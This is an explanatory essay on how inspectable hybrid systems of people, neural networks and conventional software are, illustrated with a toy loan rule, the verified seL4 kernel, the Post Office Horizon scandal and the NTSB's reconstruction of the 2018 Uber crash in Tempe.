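# The legibility of systems that combine people, neural networks and conventional software

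## What makes software inspectable, and what neural networks and people change

A system's legibility is how far a competent outsider can find out, with a practical amount of effort, what it does, why it acted as it did and what it cannot do. Programmers have worked on this for decades and have good tools for it. But many systems now in use are only partly made of conventional software. A bank may use written code to check that a loan application is complete, a neural network to estimate the risk of default, and an employee to settle the doubtful cases. No one yet knows how close such hybrid systems can come to being as inspectable as traditional software.

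These systems have three kinds of parts. Conventional software consists of programs whose rules are written in a programming language, by a person or an AI model, and which contain no trained network. In a neural component, numbers learned in training determine the behaviour, instead of rules that someone wrote. An operator is a person whose judgement the system uses while it runs, which includes a bank's loan officer but not its web designer. The parts meet at interfaces, where one passes a result to another in an agreed form.

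Inspection has to be practical, because a person with unlimited time could follow any computation by hand. The philosopher Kathleen Creel points out in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems* (2020) that checking a long enough program would take more than a human lifetime, so a program whose every step can be traced in principle can still be opaque in practice.

### Legible to whom

A developer fixing a fault needs to find the faulty line. An operator needs to know, perhaps within seconds, whether to trust the figure on the screen. An accident investigator needs a record of the run, and a court needs grounds for believing that record. A refused applicant wants to know what to correct or contest. One system can serve some of these people well and others hardly at all. That difference mattered a great deal with Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system.

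The IEEE, an engineering body that writes technical standards, has tried to define transparency in a way an assessor can check. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, describe a draft standard for systems ranging from robots to loan recommenders. It sets levels of transparency from 0 to 5, separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. In their simplified version for robots, an investigator at level 2 gets a time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's actions. Level 3 adds the robot's high-level decisions, and level 4 adds the reasons for them. The scale for users starts with a manual and rises to a robot that can answer "what would you do if...?" A system can score high for one group and low for another, so a lender could keep excellent logs for investigators and tell applicants nothing.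 The draft became IEEE Standard 7001-2021, and *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes an experiment in which researchers followed the standard when deciding what a service robot should tell non-expert users.

### Six questions, asked of ten lines

A small program shows what inspection involves. It takes an applicant's yearly income and total debt, both in euros, and returns a decision.

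```
MIN_INCOME = 30000
def decide(income, debt):
    if income < MIN_INCOME:
        answer = "refuse: income too low"
    elif debt > income / 2:
        answer = "refuse: debt too high"
    else:
        answer = "accept"
    log(income, debt, answer)
    return answer
```

An outsider can put six questions to it, and to any other part of a system.

1. *Can someone read it before it runs?* The text above is source code, the form in which programmers write. A reader who has never visited the bank can tell that an income of €29,999 leads to a refusal, whatever the debt.
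2. *Can the system log it?* A log is the stored record of what passed between parts during a run. The ninth line writes one: two figures in, one answer out.
3. *Can someone replay it?* To replay a run is to feed the recorded input back in and reproduce what happened. The version history, a dated record of every edit, supplies the program as it stood on the day. A debugger, which halts a program at a chosen line and displays its current values, then lets an investigator watch the refusal come about.
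4. *Can someone test it alone?* The rule needs no bank around it. A tester can call it with incomes of €29,999 and €30,000 and compare the answers with the specification, the statement of what the part must do.
5. *Can someone bound it?* A bound is a statement about what the part will never do, on any input. Only one path leads to "accept", and it requires an income of at least €30,000. It also follows that a higher income, with the same debt, never turns an acceptance into a refusal.
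6. *Can someone change it with predictable effect?* Raise the minimum to €32,000, and only applicants earning at least €30,000 but less than €32,000 can get a different answer.

Tests catch mistakes and also serve as documentation. Kroll (2018), in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability*, notes that programmers often regard tests as some of the best and most current documentation a system has, and that some write them first, so that the tests become the specification in practice. Even a simple calculation runs too fast for anyone to follow, but Creel observes that a person can understand it afterwards from the code and the run's logs.

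A ten-line program makes conventional software look easier to inspect than it often is, though. Creel separates three things a person might know: which procedure a program carries out, how the code carries it out, and what happened in one run on particular hardware and data. Knowing one of these does not guarantee knowing the others. Her example of software becoming less legible is the climate model, which grows as scientists join sub-models of cloud, ocean and ice. To keep the whole model working, they add kludges, which are local fixes with no theoretical reason behind them, until the tidy description of the model may no longer match what it computes. Well-used code can also contain unnoticed faults. Scientists on the Dark Energy Survey, a cosmology project, found coding errors unknown to their field only when they compared the outputs of two standard software packages running the same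 calculation.

### Replacing the rule with a small network

Suppose the bank swaps the rule for a neural network with the same two inputs. A very small one might compute three intermediate values and combine them into a score:

$$h_j = \max(0,\; a_j \cdot \text{income} + b_j \cdot \text{debt} + c_j), \quad j = 1, 2, 3$$

$$\text{score} = d_1 h_1 + d_2 h_2 + d_3 h_3 + e$$

The bank lends if the score is above zero. People loosely call the thirteen constants the network's weights, and nobody chooses them. Training starts with random values. It then applies the formulas to past loans, measures how far the scores are from what those borrowers did, and adjusts every constant slightly to reduce the error, repeating these steps many times.

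After the swap, the bank can still log each decision. It can also replay one, provided it kept the thirteen numbers it was using that day. Kroll argues that engineers can make any computer system reproducible, including one that needs randomness, and that failing to do so is poor practice. But the log is less informative than before. The bank can record the three intermediate values, but they have no names, so an investigator who sees that the second one was 4.7 learns very little.

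How easily a person can read a neural network depends on its size. If it has two inputs, anyone can draw the region of acceptance on graph paper, and the network is about as legible as the rule. A real lender's data has more inputs. One Benelux data set has 33, and trying only ten values of each would mean 10<sup>33</sup> combinations. Creel grants that someone with the weights and the input could trace a smaller network's whole response. The trace still would not make clear why the network classified the case correctly, or how much each unit contributed.

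A neural network can still be tested, but there is less of a specification to test it against. Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2019), in *Autonomics*, compare two ways of guarding against heat. An engineer can specify that a switch must close at 80 degrees and check that it does. If a component is instead trained on good and bad examples of handling heat, it is unclear how to state what it must do, either before building it or when testing it. A system can also pass a test despite making a mistake. In another of their hypothetical examples, a factory delivery vehicle drives between two posts set slightly further apart than its own width. This looks right, but the vehicle may have misclassified one of the posts, and the tester could only find out from a report of what its perception produced.

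Bounds on a network's output are easy to calculate when it has thirteen parameters, but hard when it has millions. Harel and colleagues wrote in 2019 that even the concepts of testing and verifying networks still needed extensive research. It is easier to leave the network alone and put ordinary code around it. If the €30,000 check stays in place ahead of the network, nobody earning less gets a loan, whatever the weights are. That bound is as firm as before, but it covers only income.

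Neural networks weaken predictable change most. The network has no line that sets the minimum income, so to alter its policy the bank must retrain it. Retraining can change all thirteen numbers at once, including those that governed cases nobody meant to touch. This is entanglement, where changing one thing alters the behaviour of others in ways the interface does not show. Retraining can alter decisions even when no change is intended. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (2026) compared models trained on identical data with different random starting points. Predictions for the same person varied more with neural networks than with logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up weighted inputs, and the decisions that flipped clustered near the threshold for treatment. The decision on a loan applicant close to the bank's threshold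 could likewise depend on the random numbers from which training began.

Researchers have tried to make neural networks readable. In *Comprehensible Credit-Scoring Knowledge Visualization Using Decision Tables and Diagrams* (2004), Mues, Huysmans and colleagues started with if-then rules that an algorithm had extracted from a network trained on the Benelux data, a set of 3,123 past cases. Five rules for refusal, with acceptance as the default, classified new applicants with high accuracy. Written out in full, the rules filled a table of 192 columns, which the researchers reduced to 14. They could then check by eye that the table had no gaps or contradictions.

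The table treats one group of applicants oddly. They have been customers for three years or less, own no property, have at most €12.40 in savings, work outside one particular sector of the economy and want cash for a year or less. The table accepts them if their income is €719 or below and refuses them if it is higher. The ten-line program rules out this kind of reversal, and a credit manager reading the table would presumably want to remove it. Extracting the table was useful because nobody would find the reversal by looking at the network's weights. But how closely the table matches the network depends on the extraction method, and high accuracy on new applicants does not prove that the two agree on this case.

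### Replacing the rule with a loan officer

If a loan officer makes the decision instead, the outsider can read the bank's lending manual but cannot inspect the judgement the officer uses in applying it. The log can hold the file, the decision and a stated reason, but that reason may not be what caused the decision. Kroll remarks that we do not understand how people make decisions, and that we often accept a justification from them that is unconnected to how they reached the result.

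An officer's decision cannot be replayed, because no one can restore the state she was in when she made it. If she sees the same file again in March, she may remember it, or have had a bad quarter in between. A tester can give her invented applications, but the results describe her on that day, and less well if she suspects a test. As with the network, the firmest limits come from outside, for example from software that will not release more than a set sum without a second signature. A memo raising the minimum income takes effect without any retraining, and she can ask what it means for a seasonal worker, but she may also quietly go on making exceptions. Unlike the ten lines or the thirteen numbers, she can answer follow-up questions and bear responsibility for a decision.

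In a hybrid system, a human reviewer often sees the network's score before making her own judgment, which makes the two judgments hard to assess separately. Kroll cites automation bias, people's tendency to believe an answer more readily because a machine produced it. If the score sways her, the network's instability affects her judgment too. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) set up a field experiment on this at a highly selective American college. It used two models for predicting admission, built by the same procedure from slightly different training data. They performed about equally well overall, but their predictions for individuals differed substantially, placing the same applicant in different tenths of the ranking. A reviewer who sees one score cannot tell that an equally good model would have produced a different one.

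### Two views of the missing source code

Kroll thinks much of this worry is misplaced. In his view, calling a system inscrutable is a category error because it treats the machinery as the thing to understand and ignores the people who chose it. An outsider can examine why someone decided the network was fit to judge loans, along with the bank's goals, the alternatives it rejected and the tests it ran. Kroll calls this intensional understanding. An outsider can also study the system's inputs, outputs and outcomes, which he calls extensional understanding. His example is ProPublica's audit of COMPAS, a score used in American bail decisions, which found that the system wrongly rated black arrestees as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones. He writes that disclosing source code is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for understanding. When a system remains opaque, he thinks it is because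 those in control withhold information or never did the work.

Kroll also gives a lending example, in which a model might learn that well-dressed borrowers repay because clothing goes with income. Good clothes do not make anyone creditworthy, and a competent review would reject the model on that ground. The example supports his argument less than it seems to, because reviewers must first find out that the model relies on clothing. That is easy if clothing is a named input and much harder if the input is a photograph. Kroll concedes that audits can never guarantee to uncover a mechanism, and that how to test learned systems from the inside is far from settled. His argument holds well for accountability, since a bank that cannot say why it trusts its network should not use it. It is weaker on bounds and predictable change, where the outsider wants to know about inputs that nobody has tried.

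Harel and colleagues consider the mechanism itself and are more pessimistic. In conventional software, a compiler uses fixed rules to translate source code into the low-level instructions the machine runs. Whatever is true of the source should therefore be true of the compiled program, and an edit to the source carries through to it. They believe that for very large networks, even once tools can extract the tacit rules, those rules will have a "very different" relation to the network's actual workings. The Benelux table is a small example of what that could mean. If the bank deletes the €719 condition from the table, the network still scores applicants as before. The bank could run the corrected table instead of the network, but it would then be using conventional software. Harel and colleagues give no experimental evidence for their belief about future tools, and they do not claim that the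 extracted rules will be unrelated to the network's workings.

The same comparison can also support optimism about understanding neural networks. Chris Olah's *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022) treats a network's weights like a compiled program that has to be understood without its source code. Engineers reverse engineer such programs by working out what each location in memory stands for. They can do this despite the astronomical number of possible inputs because code is a short description of what the program does on all of them, and a network's weights are also a finite description. In a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah said that training goes straight from a goal to parameters, with "never anything like source code in the middle". He expects recovering an equivalent of source code to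 be at least as hard as reverse engineering the Linux kernel, the core of a large operating system, with no prior knowledge of it, but possibly still feasible.

Olah and Harel's group agree that neural networks have no source code, but disagree about whether anything in the weights can serve the same purpose. A compiled program had an author, so a reverse engineer has good reason to expect an orderly design. Researchers have no such assurance with a network, so the case for Olah's view depends on what they find inside it. He reports one encouraging result from interpretability research, the study of networks' inner workings. In a network that classifies images, his group identified units that respond to curves, understood them well enough to rewrite that part of the network from scratch, and substituted their own version. This is close to editing source code, but it covers a small portion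 of one image network, and the claim by Harel and colleagues concerns very large networks.

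## Two conventional systems: the seL4 kernel and the Post Office's Horizon

Conventional programs vary so much in how easily people can inspect them that making a neural network "as inspectable as traditional software" could be a high standard or a low one. Two systems with no trained network illustrate the range. Engineers have proved mathematically that seL4, a small part of an operating system, does what its specification requires. The Post Office's Horizon system reported money missing from branches that had lost none, and courts convicted hundreds of people based on its figures.

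### seL4: proving what a program cannot do

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the machine. It chooses which program runs next and which areas of memory each program may use, so a mistake in it can undermine everything else on the computer. seL4 is a microkernel, which means its designers kept only essential functions in the kernel and left jobs such as file storage to ordinary programs. A team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, finished the first full proof in 2009. The kernel then had 8,700 lines in the programming language C and 600 lines of assembly code, which specifies the processor's instructions directly.

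According to Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind the project, the proof covered 7,500 of the lines of C and was 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages. People wrote it by hand, and a proof checker called Isabelle checked every step. Design, documentation, coding and proof took about 25 person-years, including time spent inventing the tools.

The proof connects three descriptions of the same kernel. The top one, an abstract specification, states what each request to the kernel may do. The middle one, an executable specification, adds the algorithms. *Experience Report* (Klein, Derrin and Elphinstone, 2009) describes using Haskell, a language close to mathematical notation, for this layer. The bottom one is the C code. In the 2009 version, for example, the abstract specification let the kernel pick any program that was ready to run. The executable specification had it search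 a set of queues in order of priority, and the C code did the same with arrays and linked lists in memory.

The team had to show that a lower description never does anything the one above it forbids. Let *s* be a state of the upper description and *t* a state of the lower one, and let *R*(*s*, *t*) mean that the two match. For every step the lower description can take, the proof must establish that

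$$R(s,t)\ \text{and}\ t \to t' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{there is an } s' \text{ with } s \to s' \ \text{and}\ R(s',t').$$

In words, if the C code can move from *t* to *t′*, the specification must permit some move from *s* that ends in a state matching *t′*. If the two also match when the kernel starts, they match after any number of steps. The argument therefore covers every sequence of requests, whereas a test covers only one. Such a proof is the strongest kind of answer to whether a part can be bounded. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* notes that the proof rules out whole classes of common error, such as writing past the end of an area of memory.

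The work also uncovered about 460 bugs, of which only 160 were in the C code (NICTA 2009). The others were in the design and the specifications, so even a specification that experts wrote for a proof needed many corrections.

A correct proof also guarantees only what its specification states. In the scheduling example, a kernel that always ran the least urgent program first would have satisfied the abstract specification. Anyone who wanted to know whether urgent programs ran first had to read the middle layer. The seL4 Foundation warns more generally that users may expect things of the kernel that none of the proved properties capture.

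In 2009 the team assumed that the compiler translated the C code correctly. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues later reported proofs that the compiled program does what the C code specifies and that the kernel enforces its rules on access and the flow of information. The project's leader, Gernot Heiser, explains on his blog, microkerneldude, that checking the compiled program removes the risk that the compiler is faulty or sabotaged, and the risk that its writers understood the rules of C differently from the kernel's writers.

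| What the guarantee depends on | In 2009 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| The C code follows the specification | Proved | Proved |
| The compiler and linker produce a faithful program | Assumed | Proved for some platforms |
| The specification enforces access and information-flow rules | Not yet proved | Proved for some configurations |
| Start-up code, assembly code and cache handling are right | Assumed | Assumed, after manual review |
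| The processor behaves as documented | Assumed | Assumed |

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* says researchers could in theory close the remaining gaps in the low-level code, though combining all the proofs in one framework is still a serious scientific challenge. Anyone relying on seL4 also has to check which properties hold for their own processor and settings.

If a change to the kernel breaks a guarantee, the proof fails, so developers cannot miss an unforeseen effect on a proved property. But the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another, and a small change that affects several of them can require reworking a large amount of proof.

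The effort required is also why so little software has been proved correct in this way. At seL4's rate, a million lines would take almost 2,900 person-years. That estimate is too pessimistic, since the tools now exist, but it gives an idea of the scale of the work. NICTA's slides listed a million-line system under future work. The practical strategy is to prove the kernel and use it to isolate unproved programs from one another. This would not have helped the Post Office, because a proved kernel can stop one program from interfering with another's memory, but it can't stop an accounting program from recording the same £8,000 four times.

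### How Horizon created shortfalls

Fujitsu and its predecessor ICL built Horizon, which the Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. Sub-postmasters, who are mostly self-employed people running a branch under contract, entered every sale and payment at the counter. At the end of an accounting period they counted the cash, and Horizon compared it with what its records implied:

$$\text{shortfall} = (\text{opening cash} + \text{recorded receipts} - \text{recorded payments}) - \text{counted cash}$$

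The Post Office treated a shortfall as a debt. But the software can also create a shortfall when nobody has taken anything, by recording a receipt twice or losing a payment.

The High Court's *Technical Appendix to Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019) explains how several of the bugs worked. One is named after Dalmellington in Scotland, where a sub-postmistress was recording the arrival of £8,000 in cash in 2015. The screen failed to clear, and each further press of the Enter key recorded the delivery again. Horizon logged four deliveries, so its accounts showed £24,000 more cash than the branch had received. Fujitsu searched its records and found 112 such duplicates at 88 branches over about five years. Most had already been corrected, but Fujitsu had not known of the underlying fault.

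An older bug came to light at the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk. In the first version of Horizon, each counter kept its own copy of the branch's records, and messaging software passed new entries between counters. Sometimes the copying stalled, so a cash transfer that staff had accepted at one counter could still look outstanding at another, where they could accept it again. In 2005 this left the branch with a false loss of about £3,500.

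These are ordinary programming faults, which engineers traced by reading logs and code. In the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd (No 6: Horizon Issues)* (2019), a case brought by more than 500 sub-postmasters, Mr Justice Fraser found that the original system, in use until 2010, was not remotely robust. He thought its successor was only slightly better at first, but much better from 2017. An internal paper that the inquiry later published, the *Note on Potential Appeal of Horizon Judgment* (2019), presented that last finding as reassuring but acknowledged that the Post Office had otherwise "lost on virtually every point".

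### The same records, seen from two sides of the counter

Horizon kept good records by the standards of its time. Fujitsu's support staff had a Known Error Log, which described faults, their symptoms and what to do about them. An audit store held a record of what had passed through the counters. The High Court's glossary lists two of the safeguards around such data: sequence numbers for entries, and hash codes, which are short values computed from the data that change if anyone alters it. These protect a record after the system has stored it, but they don't help if the record was wrong from the beginning. In a case like Dalmellington's, the store would preserve the incorrect record of four £8,000 deliveries.

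A sub-postmaster could see very little of this. Branch reports went back 42 days in the original system and 60 in the later one. Horizon did not warn users about known bugs. Sub-postmasters could ring a helpline, but they could not search the error log to find out whether another branch had the same problem. They also could not be sure that every entry was their own. The High Court found that Fujitsu staff could insert transactions into a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied for years that this was possible. Even the Post Office had to ask Fujitsu for extracts from the audit store, and its contract covered only a limited number of requests a year.

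Horizon was very legible in principle. Its rules were in source code, it logged its runs, and a programmer could test a suspect part. A Fujitsu engineer with the right permissions could have answered most of the six questions, but the sub-postmaster whose money was at stake could answer almost none. Written rules guarantee only legibility in principle, which means that the materials for an answer exist. Legibility in practice also depends on whether the person who needs the answer can get those materials, work through them in time, and count on whoever holds them to cooperate.

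Horizon was also very large, so access alone would not have settled everything. By the 2019 trial, each side had an expert working from thousands of internal documents. The experts agreed that there was strong evidence of bugs causing lasting errors in branch accounts, but could only put the number of such bugs between 12 and 29. A lone defendant on trial over one branch, without those documents, had no realistic chance of doing this work.

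The people best placed to look for faults in Horizon also had reasons not to. Sub-postmasters had to make good any unexplained shortfall, and the Post Office gained nothing by finding that a bug had caused it. In 2010 a fault in the newer version of Horizon affected about 60 branches. Notes from a meeting of Post Office and Fujitsu staff record the worry that, if the problem became widely known, it might make branches lose confidence in the system and affect ongoing court cases. The Post Office was often the prosecutor in those cases. During the later group litigation, it resisted handing over the Known Error Log.

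A public inquiry led by Sir Wyn Williams, a retired judge, has come to a similar view. In the first volume of his report, published in July 2025 and quoted by The Independent, Williams was satisfied that a number of senior and less senior employees knew, or at the very least should have known, that the original Horizon was capable of error. That volume deals mainly with the harm and with compensation. In July 2026, Williams wrote in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams* that the other five volumes, which cover events from Horizon's beginnings, were still some months away. Lloyd's *Post Office scandal* puts the number of people wrongly prosecuted at around 1,000. By the end of September 2026, the Horizon compensation schemes had paid over £1.7 billion to more than 14,000 people, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters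 affected by Post Office scandals*.

This fits Kroll's view that the people in control are to blame when a system stays opaque. It also means that replacing a neural component with written code would not by itself help anyone in the sub-postmasters' position.

### The presumption that the computer was working

English law made the imbalance worse. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer-produced document to show that the computer had been operating properly. After its repeal, courts applied a common-law presumption that the computer was working correctly unless there was evidence to the contrary. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office had a part in the change, having complained that prosecutions might fail merely because the evidence did not meet the rule's technical requirements. There were more than 900 convictions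 of sub-postmasters between 1999 and 2015.

In theory, a defendant can rebut the presumption by pointing to a fault. But, as Computer Weekly's *The Data Bill* points out, a defendant without access to the system is unlikely to have evidence of one. For a sub-postmaster, that evidence was in Fujitsu's error log, so the prosecution could rely on the absence of evidence that its own side held.

It is less clear whether the old rule would have saved them. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, which announced a call for evidence in January 2025, blames the miscarriages of justice on deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. It argues that no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court. This argument has some merit, and Section 69 was also weaker in practice than its wording suggests. In 1993 the House of Lords, then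 the highest court, accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working properly. A Post Office manager might have given similar assurances about Horizon in good faith. But a prosecutor who has to show that a system works must at least ask its supplier about known faults and answer questions about the reply. The ministry accepts that reform could make defendants better able to challenge such evidence.

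The main objection to reform is that almost every criminal case now involves some computer evidence, and proving that each phone and till worked correctly could bring the courts to a standstill. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed reinstating section 69, as Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records. Her revised amendment in March would have abolished the presumption but admitted computer evidence that nobody challenged, or that nobody could reasonably challenge. In the remaining cases, the court would have had to be satisfied that the evidence was reliable. That seems to answer most of the objection, since few defendants dispute the time on a text message. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative who had long campaigned for the sub-postmasters, added that France, Germany and India are stricter about computer evidence and that their criminal courts still function.

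Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment after the government indicated that it would act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how courts handle cases, rather than legislation. Hansard records that in the same debate Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, asked how someone harmed by a glitch could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

Reform has since moved slowly. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record a discussion of the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer was working. The committee approved draft amendments, with adjustments, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October, do not include those amendments, and the presumption remains in place.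 The amendments may not remove it even if adopted. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes their purpose as encouraging compliance with existing statutory conditions for admitting evidence, and Arbuthnot had told the Lords in March that the government's approach would leave the presumption in place.

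## The 2018 Uber crash in Tempe: a log of what each module reported

Investigators of the Uber crash had far better access to the system's records than the sub-postmasters, who could not get Horizon's. On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at 39 mph (63 km/h), with Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, behind the wheel. It was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. Uber had built the software as a chain of modules and logged their results, so the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, could follow the failure from one module to the next.

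### From sensors to safety driver

A lidar on the roof measured distances with laser light, eight radars did the same with radio waves, and eleven cameras filmed the surroundings. The software combined their data to detect objects and labelled each one a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicycle or "other", meaning unknown. It then tracked each object's movement.

The software predicted an object's path from its goal and its tracking history, which was the list of places where the sensors had already detected it. The goal depended on the object's label, so the software normally expected a bicycle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. A planner compared the predicted paths with the car's own and adjusted the steering and speed. Vasquez's job was to watch the road with her hands above the wheel and her foot above the brake, and to take over in an emergency.

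### The last 5.6 seconds

The table below condenses the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The supporting *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how investigators assembled the timeline from logged data and a playback of the sensor readings.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
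| 5.6 | Vehicle (radar) | None | First detection; not on the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (lidar) | Stationary | Treated as a new object with no history |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | New label, so no history |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | Same label, so history available |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and the left lane | History lost at every switch |
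| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | New label, so no history |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane | Same label, so history available |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planner prepares to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | No room left to steer around; emergency declared, braking held back |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Alert sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
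| 0.02 | – | – | Vasquez takes the wheel |

Herzberg was walking east, and the car was driving north in the right-hand lane. The sensors kept detecting her up to the impact. But until the last second and a half, whenever the software predicted a path for her, it predicted that she would either stay still or travel north in the next lane.

### Three faults in the written rules

The table makes one fault easy to see. Whenever the label changed, the software stopped using the object's earlier positions. A simple way to forecast where something will be τ seconds from now is to take its current position *x*(*t*) and add its recent velocity, which requires an earlier position *x*(*t* − Δ):

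$$\hat{x}(t+\tau) = x(t) + \tau \cdot \frac{x(t) - x(t-\Delta)}{\Delta}$$

Without the earlier position, there is no way to calculate velocity, and the best guess is that the object will stay where it is. Uber's method used many more factors, but the table shows that each new label before the final one still produced a stationary prediction. The sensors collected several seconds of evidence that something was crossing the road, but the software repeatedly set it aside because it could not classify the object consistently.

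The design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software could assign the goal of crossing to a pedestrian near a crosswalk, but it assigned no goal to one elsewhere. It could still have projected Herzberg's path from her speed if it had kept labelling her a pedestrian, but it never labelled her as one. Uber knew that people crossed there. Its safety drivers trained for jaywalkers and told investigators that they routinely met them, and its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times.

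The remaining fault was in how the software handled emergency braking. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or increasing the braking force faster than a set limit. In an emergency, the software delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and gave the driver time to act. If braking within those limits could no longer prevent a collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to reduce the impact.

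The one-second pause probably mattered less than the faults in the prediction rules, which had already used up more than four seconds. Uber limited the build-up of braking to 5 m/s³, so reaching the maximum permitted braking of 7 m/s² from a steady speed would take 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds. The car was already slowing gently for a turn, but only 1.2 seconds remained when the pause began. Braking at once would have reduced the force of the impact, but the NTSB found that preventing it would have required braking beyond Uber's limits.

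The Volvo XC90's own emergency braking might have prevented the collision or made it less severe, but it switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. This was partly because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and partly because the brake module had no rule for choosing between their commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

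Once investigators had found the faults, each could be described in a sentence, and Uber could rewrite the rules. The new version kept an object's history when its label changed, allowed for people crossing anywhere, removed the pause, and braked hard even when that would only make a crash less severe. Uber then ran the recorded sensor data from the crash through software from September 2018. Uber reported that the new version recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact, began braking more than four seconds before it, and avoided the collision.

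Even these changes were not quite as self-contained as an edit to a lending rule. Uber had introduced the pause because its perception software raised false alarms, and a car that brakes hard for no reason is also dangerous. Whether this written rule was safe to remove therefore depended on how the perception software behaved. Uber reported no increase in false alarms afterwards, but it was then testing at up to 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

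### Why "bicycle"?

The log could not show why the classifier gave any of these labels. Object classifiers in driving systems are normally trained networks, and the NTSB notes that such systems rely on machine learning. The NTSB describes a scheme that favoured certain sensors and more recent observations, but not how the classifier assigned a label such as "vehicle" or "bicycle" to a cluster of laser echoes. The log recorded that the label changed to "bicycle" at 2.6 seconds and back to "other" at 1.5. An investigator might guess that the bicycle's frame, or the bags or shadows around it, caused these changes, but the timeline could not confirm this.

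The NTSB's automation report states that the system never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, or predicted her goal, because she was crossing away from a crosswalk. This explains the missing goal, since the rules tied a pedestrian's goal to crosswalks, but not the wrong label, because none of the rules the report describes made the label depend on crosswalks. The agency's final analysis separates the two problems and attributes the wrong label to the general difficulty of identifying objects.

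Uber's replay does not settle the matter either, because the September 2018 software contained other changes besides the new rules, and it labelled Herzberg correctly. The replay shows that the new version as a whole would have handled the situation, but not how much each change contributed or why the classifier improved. Rerunning the original classifier on altered data, for example with the bicycle removed, to see whether the label changed would have been more informative.

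The table also depends on Uber, the company under investigation, which supplied both the data and the playback. Investigators compared Uber's figures for the car's movements with those from Volvo's recorders, and the two sets matched. But Volvo's equipment did not record Uber's labels or predicted paths, so there was no second source for those columns, which matter most.

### The driver and the company

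Investigators could also reconstruct much of what Vasquez did. An inward-facing camera showed her looking down towards the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving. She looked down again 6 seconds before the impact and looked up about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet drivers used to report problems to Uber. The tablet's log showed that she had not touched it for the previous 19 minutes, and a streaming service's records showed that her account had been playing a television programme throughout the trip.

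The streetlights were bright enough for Vasquez to see Herzberg, and her line of sight was clear. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time. It gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her. Prosecutors first charged her with negligent homicide, according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation.

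The agency also listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers as contributing factors. It cited decades of research showing that people are very bad at monitoring automation that rarely fails, and get worse as it becomes more reliable. Vasquez had completed this route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had cut the crew from two people to one to run more cars. Uber had cameras that could have revealed phone use, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings, and investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's. When Uber did check drivers between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 of them breaking the phone rule.

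Much of Uber's safety case therefore rested on a part of the system that the company had not properly tested. The interface between the software and the driver was also poor. The one-second pause was partly meant to let her take over, but the software did not signal when the pause began. It alerted her 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to react. Her role was simpler than that of the remote operators some companies employ to respond to cars' requests for guidance.

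After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and installed a camera system that chimes and notifies a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds. This made the driver's attention easier to monitor, although a camera cannot be used to predict how the driver will judge a hazard.

### A network without ready-made rows

Uber's engineers designed the software to produce a label and a predicted path for every object, so investigators could list both in a table. An end-to-end system has no such named intermediate results, because developers train a single network to go from raw input to a driving decision. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2023) explain in *End-to-end Autonomous Driving* that this approach is attractive because training can improve perception and planning together rather than separately.

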